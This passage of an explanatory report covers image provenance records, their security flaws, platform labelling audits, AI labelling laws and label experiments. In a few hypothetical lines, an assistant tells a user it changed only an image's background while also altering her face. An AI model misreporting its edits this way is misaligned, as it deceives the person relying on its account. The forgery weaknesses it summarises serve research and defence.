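| Source type | Made entirely by a trained model | Human edits |
| AI disclosure | The type of model and, optionally, its name and how far a person guided it | None |
| Starting point | None | The generated picture, with a hash of its record |

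The source type is the main field that software reads to find out whether AI made a picture. A platform has to follow the chain of records back to the first one. If it read only the newest record, it would find "human edits" and could present the flood picture as a person's work.

The generator's record can also include the prompt, any reference pictures and the settings. If it included both the film-maker's original prompt and the assistant's rewrite, anyone could see whether the film-maker or the assistant had added the stranded ambulances.

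When AI changes only part of a picture, C2PA recommends recording which part. In one example, an editing tool removes a tree from the background, and the record gives the position of a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high. Developers could use this part of the record to store a map of invented areas. It could also support an assistant's statement that it changed only the background. But if the generator redrew the whole picture and narrowed the nurse's face, a record that mentioned only the car park would be wrong, even though its signature would still be valid.

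### What a valid signature proves

If everything works, a valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the record, and that neither the record nor the protected part of the file has changed since. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded or show that the scene is true. A genuine photograph of Eastmere's car park after a pipe burst can have a perfect record and still mislead people into thinking the river flooded. The Content Credentials logo proves even less, because anyone can paste it onto a picture that has no record, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes.

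Assertions in a record use words and agreed codes, so the philosophical doubts about whether a picture can lie don't apply to them. A company that knowingly signs a false record to deceive people is lying even by the traditional definition. Cryptography makes it harder for the company to deny having signed the record, but doesn't prevent it from signing a false one.

### Losing the record on the way to the viewer

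C2PA acknowledges in its security documentation that its design does not stop anyone from removing the records completely. People often do this accidentally, by taking a screenshot or using a platform that discards records.

Even when the record arrives intact, the platform may not act on it. In March 2026, the online publication Indicator made more than 200 pictures and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test, run in September with ten AI tools. The researchers made one photorealistic picture and one video with each tool where possible, posted them from an empty account and checked for labels after 24 hours.

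| Platform | Labelled in March | Labelled in September |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) |

Platforms seem to be improving. Indicator found correct labels on only 169 of 516 posts in its first audit, in October 2025. But the two tests in the table used different tools, and the September samples are small, so the jump at Instagram may be partly chance.

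Many of the failures in March came from companies using different formats. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that OpenAI and Google put the source type in a signed C2PA record, while Meta put it in ordinary metadata, the unsigned information that cameras and programs attach to files. LinkedIn read only the signed records, so it labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both formats but couldn't interpret Google's more complex records. Each platform therefore recognised the output of two of the three companies, which would explain why both scored 67%. Instagram appeared to ignore signed records. IPTC recommends that generators use both formats, which would take developers little effort.

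In September, 15 of the 17 files had machine-readable signals of AI origin, yet the platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads. X labelled both of OpenAI's files and TikTok labelled neither, while the reverse happened with the two files from the video app CapCut. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded the files they had posted, most of the original signals were gone. The signals that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools can read were still there, which suggests that the watermarks survived. TikTok consistently added a signed record of its own label to the downloaded files, but the other platforms mostly didn't. A platform can therefore read a file's record and label the post for its own users, but still give anyone who downloads it a copy with no record.

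Test uploads go straight from the generator to the platform, so their records have the best chance of arriving intact. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 posts by other people, most of them found by searching for subjects such as floods and wars. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the researchers identified among the posts on those subjects. Some of those files may have lost their records before anyone uploaded them, and others may never have had any.

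### When a camera signs a fake

A record is only as reliable as the signer's control over its private key. In August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the photographer Adam Horshack soon found a flaw in the camera and got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. Nikon suspended the service and told users in September that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. Invalidating the certificates also removed the proof of origin from customers' genuine photographs.

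Validators continued to accept Horshack's picture after Nikon withdrew the certificates. Most didn't check by default whether a certificate was still valid, although the code to do so was available. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the withdrawal to November 2025. More than six months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. Another validator reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the withdrawal.

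The problem extends beyond Nikon to Google's Pixel Camera app, which has the highest security rating that the coalition's certification programme defines. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) includes a generated picture with a valid record that labels it as an unedited photograph from the app.

Golaszewski and colleagues, whose team includes a researcher at the US National Security Agency, found further weaknesses in the standard itself:

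- People can replace the trusted timestamp on a record, and validators then display the new date without a warning. An old flood could pass for this morning's.
- The standard lets programs leave parts of a file out of the hash. On a picture from a Pixel 10 Pro, the researchers changed the location, and a validator displayed the false one.
- Records can expire. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed a check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.
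- The coalition certifies products largely on the basis of what their makers report, without examining the source code.

The researchers conclude that C2PA is promising but that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism or legal evidence. That seems right when the record is the only evidence for a disputed picture, but a newspaper that already knows the photographer can still use one as a supporting check. Most of these faults have known remedies, such as requiring validators to check for withdrawn certificates. Version 2.3 of the standard includes some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their remaining concerns.

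### Valid records that leave out the AI

Better security wouldn't help if the signer left something out. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) examines pictures whose records list only an edit, while a watermark in the pixels shows that AI made them. The standard allows such records because it doesn't require signers to disclose AI origin, so a record can mislead even if every statement in it is true.

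The researchers generated 500 pictures and made seven versions of each, 3,500 files in all. The versions combined a watermark, an honest record and a misleading record in different ways, and some were compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The researchers submitted a picture with a misleading record to a public validator, which showed it as human-edited and didn't mention AI. The only warning was that the validator didn't recognise the researchers' home-made certificate. A certificate from an accepted issuer would have avoided that warning.

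Nemecek and colleagues propose checking both signals together and flagging any file whose watermark indicates AI when its record doesn't. Their check classified all 3,500 files correctly, including the 2,000 with a contradiction. The test was fairly easy, though, because the detector needed to read only 75% of the watermark's bits correctly, and it read 90% even in the most damaged picture. The researchers also chose the watermark, whereas a newsroom would need access to every company's detector. None of the files was a signed camera photograph, so the results can't show how often the check would wrongly flag a genuine one.

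A contradiction also doesn't prove that a scene is invented. The check would flag the nurse's real photograph if she brightened it in ChatGPT and then cropped it in an editor that records only the crop. If a forger uses a generator that adds no watermark, the check has nothing to compare.

### Finding a lost record again

A company can keep a copy of each record online and use the picture itself to find that copy. It can hide an identifier in the picture as a watermark. It can also calculate a fingerprint, a code that stays similar when someone resizes or compresses the picture, and search a registry for a match. Fingerprinting doesn't change the picture, so it also works for old archives, but the search can return the wrong record.

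If p is the chance that two unrelated pictures match and the registry holds N pictures, then

probability of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p at one in 10 million, the chance of at least one wrong match per search is about 1% for a registry of 100,000 pictures and 63% for one of 10 million. A registry of 4 billion pictures, a week's output from OpenAI's products, would return about 400 wrong matches per search. The formula treats all pairs as equally likely to match, but errors cluster among pictures that look alike.

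*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested both approaches. At that false-match rate, the best fingerprint found 75.5% of altered pictures. Its training data can't be used commercially, and the best method without that restriction found 65.0%. TrustMark's error-correcting detectors reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked pictures, so Kazempourradi and colleagues advise checking for a specific expected message. Someone who comes across a picture doesn't know what message to expect, but a fingerprint search could suggest a record, which the watermark could then confirm.

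Watermarks and fingerprints sometimes failed on different pictures. When the researchers applied both to the same set of altered copies, at least one worked on 69% of them, so nearly a third would still have had no record. The two can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint so much that 62.0% of pictures no longer matched their originals. A company can avoid this by calculating the fingerprint after it adds the watermark.

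A recovered record may belong to a similar picture rather than the same one. If someone edits a signed photograph of Eastmere's entrance to add a little water, a search may return the record of the original. The viewer should therefore see the original beside the edited copy, and an assistant should say that the record belongs to a picture that looks like this one.

### Privacy

Someone who films police violence may want people to believe the footage without finding out who filmed it. A record that gives the time, place and device could put that person in danger, so privacy and human rights groups have been wary of the standard. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a review for the World Privacy Forum, examines how the records connect to identity systems and create a new source of data for companies to store and use. Even without a name, a certificate unique to one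 camera could link all the pictures that camera has signed. Prompts included in a record can also contain personal details. A fingerprint in a record can reveal what a picture shows, because researchers have reconstructed recognisable pictures from some kinds of fingerprint.

C2PA (2025) describes the standard as opt-in and lists privacy and human rights among its requirements. A device or service can sign a record instead of a person, and the core standard now leaves how to express someone's identity to separate specifications. The coalition advises developers to get users' consent before including their prompts in a record.

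Some of the weaknesses that Golaszewski and colleagues found began as privacy protections. Programs can leave a location out of the hash so that a photographer can delete it later without breaking the signature, but this also lets someone else insert a false one. Checks for withdrawn certificates are optional because looking up a single certificate reveals which signer's picture somebody is viewing. Downloading a complete list of withdrawn certificates would reveal much less, but the standard forbids such lists. The researchers argue that lists would be better for both privacy and security, and suggest extra signatures as a safer way to delete a location. If they are right, changes to the standard could fix these faults without exposing photographers.

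### Signing real photographs instead

A photographer has good reason to keep a record showing that a camera took the picture, whereas a forger would want to remove one that discloses AI. Signing photographs also doesn't require the developers of AI generators to cooperate, so it can help even when a fake comes from an open-weight model that doesn't mark its output. If Eastmere really floods and its manager forges an AI watermark onto the photographs, the photographer can offer the camera's signed record as evidence that they are real.

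In May 2026, Canon began offering a C2PA system for two of its professional cameras to news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Canon, 2026). Sony opened its camera authenticity service to individual photographers on 2 December, according to *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers* (Pageau, 2026). Photographers can now share the result of a check as a web page, which is useful when a platform strips the origin record from the file.

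Apple (2026) added a camera mode to the iPhone 18 Pro in which the sensor signs the data it captures and Apple's servers turn that data into a reference image that nobody can alter. Viewers can compare the finished photograph with this image, as they might with a film negative, and see the edits for themselves instead of relying on a program's list. But the feature is off by default, and Apple didn't offer it in China at launch or let people in the EU take such pictures. 9to5Mac reports that Apple may also withdraw earlier authentications if it decides that someone has compromised a sensor, so honest users could lose their proof, as Nikon's customers did.

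All of these systems have to deal with someone who photographs a fake on a screen, one of the objections from software developers reported in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). To catch this, Sony checks whether the subject was three-dimensional, as described in its *Camera Authenticity Solution*, but its service covers only still pictures. A camera's private key is also harder to protect than a generator's, because a forger can buy the camera and take it apart, while an AI company can keep its key on its own servers.

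*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that removable records deter forgers only if people treat a missing record as suspicious, which requires records on real pictures as well as synthetic ones. How suspicious it should be depends on how many real photographs have one. Suppose that one picture in ten is fake, that no fake has a valid camera record, and that a share r of real photographs reach the viewer with theirs. Then

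probability that a picture without a record is fake = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − r)).

If r is 5%, the answer is about 10.5%, so a missing record means almost nothing. If r is 90%, the answer is about 53%. That is a good reason to look more closely, but nearly half of the pictures without records would still be real, including some from people with older phones and some from witnesses who left out the record for their own safety. Those witnesses become less free to opt out as more cameras sign photographs.

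## What does the law require, and which generators escape it?

Marking generated pictures was voluntary in the European Union until 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply. A provider, which puts an AI system on the market under its own name, now has to mark what the system makes. Deployers, which use AI systems professionally, have to tell people about deepfakes. A provider based outside the EU has the same duty if it offers its system there.

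### Marks that software can read

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a form that software can read and to make it detectable as AI-generated. The marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". *Provenance, Not Proof*, a United Nations University commentary, points out that this wording allows for the limits of current technology. A provider doesn't break the law just because someone removes a mark.

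The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the Commission's reading of Article 50, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. On this reading, providers must give people a way to check for the hidden mark but don't have to add a visible label. People should receive the information by the time they are first exposed to the content, which for hidden marks the Commission takes to be the moment someone decides to check. A provider therefore complies even if a person scrolls past the flood at Eastmere without suspecting anything and learns nothing from the mark.

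Providers don't have to mark minor edits, such as cropping, lightening a picture or removing red-eye. They do have to mark a replaced face, or the removal of a person if it changes the picture's meaning. The European Commission's list of exempt edits also includes "sharpening for enhanced clarity", which is harder to classify because a generative tool that sharpens a tiny face invents most of it. The exemption covers only edits that don't change the meaning, so a new face on a suspect should need a mark. But the tool would have to detect that its sharpening had changed the meaning. A provider can avoid this problem by marking everything its generator produces, although a brightened photograph then gets the same mark as an invented scene.

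### Labels on deepfakes

Under Article 50(4), deployers must disclose deepfakes with a label that people can see or hear without any tool, so the provider's hidden mark doesn't count. A deepfake is an image, recording or video, made or altered by AI, that resembles existing people, places or events and could wrongly be taken to be "authentic or truthful".

The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly, to include things that could plausibly exist. A realistic flood picture showing a hospital would therefore still be a deepfake if the hospital's name were changed. The test is how the foreseeable audience, including any children or older people, would take the picture, and the deployer doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. A cartoon of a historical event isn't a deepfake, and neither is a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower.

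The duty is lighter for works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. The deployer still has to disclose the deepfake, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. For the film-maker's flood, a notice at the start of the film could be enough, with no label across the shot. The picture of the health minister rowing through the lobby in a top hat should also qualify, because the joke is obvious. If a work is both creative and informative, the ordinary duty applies. The Commission also excludes realistic AI-generated Holocaust scenes shared on social media from the lighter duty.

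The law seems to bar an emergency planner from testing hospital staff with an unlabelled AI-generated picture of a flood, even if the staff agreed to surprise drills when they took the job. The hospital is using AI professionally, and the only full exception for deepfakes is for law enforcement.

The person with the fake news post may have no duty at all. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity, which the European Commission says can include making deepfakes and spreading them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional. Platforms that only carry other people's pictures aren't deployers either, though the Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels. Other EU law requires the largest platforms to deal with risks such as disinformation.

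### Deadlines and fines

Shortly before the rules took effect, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave providers whose systems were already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to start marking. Deployers got no extension for labelling deepfakes.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). When one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the European Union's AI Office enforces the law instead of national authorities. The office can order the company to provide access to the system. If the company doesn't comply, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

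### The Code of Practice

Article 50 doesn't specify which marks to use. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) explains that the code generally requires at least two layers of marking for pictures: digitally signed metadata, such as Content Credentials, and an imperceptible watermark. Providers must also offer detection tools, usually free of charge. Tools that look for signs of AI in unmarked pictures are optional because they aren't yet reliable enough.

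Signatories also agree not to deliberately remove existing metadata marks from pictures their systems are given to edit, as far as this is technically feasible. They must also forbid their users to remove marks, according to IPTC (2026). The Code gives deployers an EU icon for labelling deepfakes, but they can use an equivalent label.

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one of the Code's two sections, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the providers' section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list doesn't include xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent. Those companies must still obey Article 50 if they offer generators in the EU, but they have to demonstrate compliance another way.

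### How OpenAI and Anthropic comply

OpenAI marks pictures worldwide with both Content Credentials and SynthID. Its text watermark is on by default only for ChatGPT users in the EU, and programmers elsewhere can turn it on. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, watermark coverage of OpenAI's output varies by model and type of content. OpenAI warns customers that none of these marks replaces a visible label that the law may require.

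Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes watermarks in text, and Content Credentials on files such as PNG and JPEG images. The company applies both worldwide, which UNU notes is more than the law requires, and has added marking to many models released before August. But Anthropic doesn't mention a watermark in the pixels, the second layer the Code generally expects for images. A screenshot of a chart Claude drew could therefore have no mark. Anthropic has a free public tool for checking files, but it limits its text-watermark detector to approved organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers.

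### China, California and India

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and an amendment the following year moved its start to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. India added labelling rules to its regulations for online services on 20 February 2026.

| | Visible or hidden? | Who has duties? | Penalties |
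|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Hidden marks on generated content, visible labels on deepfakes | Providers and professional deployers | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| China | Hidden marks, plus visible labels on content that could confuse people | AI services, platforms, app stores and users who post | No fines of its own; authorities apply other laws |
| California | Hidden marks, with a visible label as an option for the user | Providers with over 1 million monthly users; large platforms from 2027 | $5,000 per violation, with each day a separate violation |
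| India | Both, on realistic synthetic content | Online services that offer generation tools, and large social media platforms | Loss of legal protection against liability for users' content |

China and California have opposite defaults for visible labels. California requires the provider to offer a label but lets the user decide whether to include it, while China makes the label the default for realistic scenes. A user in China can ask for an unlabelled copy, but the provider must first make the user responsible for labelling it and then keep a record for at least six months. The film-maker could then get a clean shot, and investigators could trace the copy if it later appeared as news.

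China also relies on platforms more than the EU does. A platform has to check an uploaded file's metadata and tell viewers if it finds an AI mark. If there is no mark but the platform detects signs of AI, it has to label the post as suspected AI content. This rule can catch pictures whose marks someone has removed, but a platform's mistake can also cast doubt on a real photograph.

In India, online services that break the rules can lose their normal protection from liability for what users post, a penalty that is hard to compare with a fine. This is a serious threat to a social network. It may matter less to the company behind a generator, because a court might decide that a picture made by the company's own model was never just a user's content, and so was never protected.

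### Do these laws cover what a model says or refuses?

Most of these duties concern files and labels. The EU's one general rule about what an assistant discloses is Article 50(1), which requires providers to design their assistants so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission adds that an AI agent should disclose whom it is acting for. But none of the four labelling laws requires an assistant to describe its pictures truthfully. An assistant could tell the nurse that it had changed only the background when it had also narrowed her face, and the file could still carry every mark that Article 50 requires.

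The law does address refusing requests for some sexual images. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers general-purpose generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider hasn't taken adequate precautions. The regulation lists "refusal training" among the possible precautions, along with filters and cleaning the training data. It doesn't apply this approach to fake scenes of floods or ballot-stuffing.

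India's rules go further and require a service that offers a generator to take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making unlawful synthetic content, including false documents and deceptive portrayals of real people or of events that never happened. This is close to a legal duty to refuse the fake news post. A service could meet that duty with filters, without training the model to be honest. The rules also don't set a success rate that an auditor could test.

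China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to stop illegal output and to correct the model, for example through further training. China's labelling measures don't specify what a model must refuse, and California's Act covers only disclosure and detection.

### How many generators mark their pictures?

Before these laws took effect, most image generators did not adequately mark their output. Rijsbosch and two colleagues examined 50 widely used generators for a survey published in 2025. Only 38% had adequate machine-readable marking, and 18% put visible labels on deepfakes.

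In the September 2026 test of platforms by Rijsbosch and a different group of colleagues, nearly all the files from ten AI tools carried machine-readable signals. That suggests progress, but ten tools can't represent a market with hundreds of small apps. The test also took place before the December deadline for older systems, and no survey has yet measured the deadline's effect.

Most new pictures could carry marks even if most generators didn't add any, because a few large companies such as OpenAI make so many of them. But someone who wants an unmarked picture only needs to find one generator that doesn't mark its output.

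### What a missing mark implies

Suppose that 30% of the pictures people see are synthetic, that generators mark 60% of those, and that 90% of the marks survive until someone checks. Of 1,000 pictures, 300 are synthetic, generators mark 180 of these, and 162 keep their marks. The unmarked pictures are the other 138 synthetic ones and the 700 real ones, so about 16% of unmarked pictures are synthetic.

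In general, if s is the share of pictures that are synthetic, m the share of those that generators mark, and k the share of marks that survive, then

share of unmarked pictures that are synthetic = s(1 − mk) / (1 − smk).

The table keeps s at 30% and changes the other two:

| Synthetic pictures marked | Marks that survive | Unmarked pictures that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 23% |
| 60% | 90% | 16% |
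| 60% | 100% | 15% |
| 80% | 90% | 11% |
| 100% | 90% | 4% |

If nine in ten marks already survive, making them indestructible would help little, because 120 of the 138 unmarked synthetic pictures never had a mark. Persuading or forcing more developers to add marks would help much more. But if platforms destroy half the marks, preventing that would also make a large difference.

The formula treats all synthetic pictures alike, but people who want to deceive will remove the marks or look for generators that don't add them. Among pictures of a disputed event, a missing mark could therefore be much weaker evidence that a picture is real than the table suggests. Viewers also need to know that 16% is an average and can't establish whether a particular picture is real.

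### Who is responsible for an open-weight model?

Open-weight models are probably the hardest part of the gap to close. Article 50 covers AI systems, including those released under open-source licences, but not models released on their own. If a company builds an app on a downloaded generator and offers it in the EU, the company has to mark the app's pictures. The European Commission only encourages the model's developer to build in marking.

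Suppose someone downloads such a model, runs it at home and posts a picture of Eastmere under water. In practice, probably nobody would have to mark the picture. Article 50 doesn't apply to the developer, which released only a model. The person who posts it is acting privately, so the duty to label deepfakes doesn't apply either, and the platform only carries the picture. An authority might argue that this person became a provider by assembling a working system, but it would first have to find them.

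The first draft of the Code, from December 2025, would have narrowed this gap. It called for developers of open-weight models to train marking into the weights, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). The second draft, in March 2026, eased the obligations on model developers, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*. The human rights group WITNESS (2026) responded by asking for stronger requirements for open-weight models. The final version lets model developers join voluntarily and only recommends marking at the model level. Slaughter and May note that this fits the wording of Article 50, whose duties apply only to systems.

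Black Forest Labs, Stability AI and Alibaba all release open-weight image generators. Of the three, only Black Forest Labs has signed the Code, and it signed both sections.

The argument for a legal duty is that one developer can add marks that thousands of small apps might not. Many apps use the same few open-weight generators, and Article 50 already allows an app's provider to rely on marks that the model adds. A mark trained into a generator's weights would also cover people who run it at home and don't know about Article 50. In the invented example, if this raised the share of synthetic pictures with marks from 60% to 80%, the share of unmarked pictures that are synthetic would fall from about 16% to 11%.

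The main objection is that a determined user can retrain the model and remove the mark. The duty would then cost honest developers money and barely slow down forgers. Developers also can't recall the copies that people already have, which makes the duty hard to enforce through licences. In California, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the marking, but this doesn't stop the customer from running a copy they have already downloaded.

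A strict duty could also discourage universities and hobbyists from publishing models, or lead developers to release them from countries without such rules. To keep forgers from getting its detector, a developer has to run a checking service, even if it gave the model away for free.

These objections are strongest against a duty to make marks impossible to remove. They are much weaker against a duty to release image generators with marking on by default, because most people who share generated pictures have no reason to retrain a model. The EU's ban on intimate images offers a possible standard. It requires precautions that hold up against foreseeable workarounds "without significant technical modification", and it takes into account whether the developer released the system as open source. Under that standard, a watermark that anyone could turn off by deleting one line of code wouldn't be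 enough, but the developer wouldn't be at fault if someone retrained the whole network.

From 1 January 2027, California will also prohibit websites from knowingly offering downloads of generators that don't add the required disclosures. A few large sites are easier to supervise than thousands of anonymous developers. Forgers could still get noncompliant generators from smaller sites or from each other, but a student who downloads a popular generator for a school project would probably get one that marks its pictures.

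## Do people judge pictures better when origin is disclosed?

Labelling laws help viewers only if labels improve their judgement, so that they believe fewer false claims without also rejecting more true ones. Making people suspicious isn't enough, because generated pictures sometimes illustrate true stories, and a false story may come with a genuine photograph.

### Do people notice and understand labels?

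In a laboratory, people do notice labels. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people looking at real and AI-generated faces. Brain responses were the same for both kinds of face but varied with the label. Labels drew attention early, and incorrect labels prompted people to re-evaluate the face.

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans one post each, usually with a small banner under the picture. Some participants said they had missed the banner at first, and a social media feed offers more distractions than a single post. Platforms also differ in how they display the same information. In examples from February 2026 in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, LinkedIn automatically put a Content Credentials icon on a generated picture,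 while Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube showed an AI label after the person posting it had opted in.

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI image. Some versions included a photo credit or an AI label. Participants were bad at remembering where the picture came from, and many thought the real photograph was synthetic. Labels did little to correct these mistakes.

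People who notice a label may infer too much from it. In experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, participants said that an "AI-generated" label helped them understand how the picture was made, which is its purpose. They also said that it at least somewhat helped them tell whether the content was true, although the label doesn't indicate that.

### Does a label make people more accurate?

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in late 2023, using posts with pictures that fact-checkers had already identified as AI-generated and misleading. Labels of various kinds reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. After a drop of 0.25, the average person who saw a label believed the claims about as much as someone at the 40th percentile of those who didn't.

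Every claim in those experiments was false, so a participant who disbelieved everything would have got a perfect score. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) also included true claims. They showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States 24 posts, with equal numbers of true and false claims, half of each paired with photographs and half with AI images. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on all the AI images, and one saw labels that were wrong a third of the time.

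Labels helped people slightly in rejecting false claims illustrated with AI images. Participants correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% of the time when it didn't. But people who saw labels were also more likely to reject true claims illustrated with AI images and to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs.

To measure the overall effect, Höltervennhoff and colleagues calculated each person's sensitivity,

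d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of true claims the person believed, F is the share of false claims they believed, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A person who believes everything and a person who believes nothing both have a sensitivity of zero, because neither can tell true from false. Average sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For illustration, someone who believed half of the true claims and 32% of the false ones would score 0.47, and would drop to 0.41 by believing 34% of the false ones.

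That decline is tiny and only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that labels make people worse at judging claims, but better evidence that labels don't make them think harder about whether a claim is true. Participants seem to have taken the label as a sign that a claim was false, even when a third of the labels were wrong. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar result from two experiments with 11,044 people. Labels made participants less likely to believe political news posts with AI images and less willing to share them, even when the claims were true.

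Results from experiments with text are more mixed. In one with over 400 people, described by The Debrief, an AI label made false science posts seem more credible and correct ones less so. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read messages about public policy, which shifted their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Telling them that AI wrote the message didn't reduce the effect. That may be reasonable, because an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it. A photograph is evidence only if a camera was there, so an AI label should matter more for a picture.

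### "Made with AI" or "may mislead"?

A label can describe how a picture was made ("made with AI") or its possible effect on viewers ("may mislead"). In their first experiment, Wittenberg and colleagues found that an "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for "manipulated" and 0.23 for "false". The difference between "AI-generated" and "false" was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, labeling a picture as both AI-generated and potentially misleading reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

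The label's wording made more difference to whether people said they would share the post. The "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on willingness to share in either experiment, whereas the other three labels in the first experiment all reduced it. People may share a picture because it is funny or supports their side, even if they know AI made it.

A later German experiment found no difference between the two kinds of wording. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 Instagram users a mixture of real and AI-generated posts in April 2025 and asked whether each event had taken place. The label "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations, and "misleading" reduced it by 0.28. However, smaller text under "misleading" also said that the post contained AI-generated media. The experiment therefore compared a process label with a combined one,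 and didn't test a warning about harm alone.

A warning about harm is also harder to apply correctly. A generator's developer can truthfully put "made with AI" on every file, but whether the picture of the flood at Eastmere General misleads anyone depends on the caption. The warning "may mislead" would be out of place on the film-maker's post about the production design and too weak on a news post. These experiments put their harm warnings on misleading pictures, so they don't measure the drawbacks of putting the same warning on harmless ones.

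### Can people disregard a video they know is fake?

A deepfake may still influence viewers who see, understand and believe its label, according to three experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026). In the first, 75 people were warned that the particular video they were about to watch was a deepfake. They then saw a fictional local official, John Carter, appear to admit taking a bribe. Another 100 people watched a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession.

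Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning it was impossible to say. The average was 0.87 among those who saw the deepfake and −0.40 among those who couldn't hear the confession. Of the 52 people who accepted that the video was fake, 28 still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

The second experiment added a real video with an actor playing Carter, and a general warning that deepfakes exist. The third used a vegan influencer who appeared to confess to eating meat. The table gives the share of participants who judged the person guilty because of the video:

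| | No warning | General warning | Warning about this video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the official | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real video of the official | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Deepfake of the influencer | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Real video of the influencer | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

Specific warnings therefore helped a lot, but about half of the viewers still relied on a fake. The groups were small, and the 47.1% comes from only 34 people, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 31% to 63%.

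The general warning made people less willing to judge Carter guilty, even when the video was real, though it didn't make them more likely to call the video a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings because such warnings may weaken trust in all video.

Participants had to decide whether a fictional man, Carter, was guilty, and some may have treated the video as a clue about how the story was supposed to go. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. If that explains the result, people might be better at ignoring a fake video of a real person.

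Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, repeated the test with two much larger samples of 1,250 British adults each. Participants first read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a woman accused a local politician of being the driver. The warning said the content was likely to be false as well as fake, and stayed on screen for at least five seconds. It reduced the video's influence but didn't eliminate it. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the supposed witness had convictions for fraud. The warning and this information together removed only about half of the deepfake's effect.

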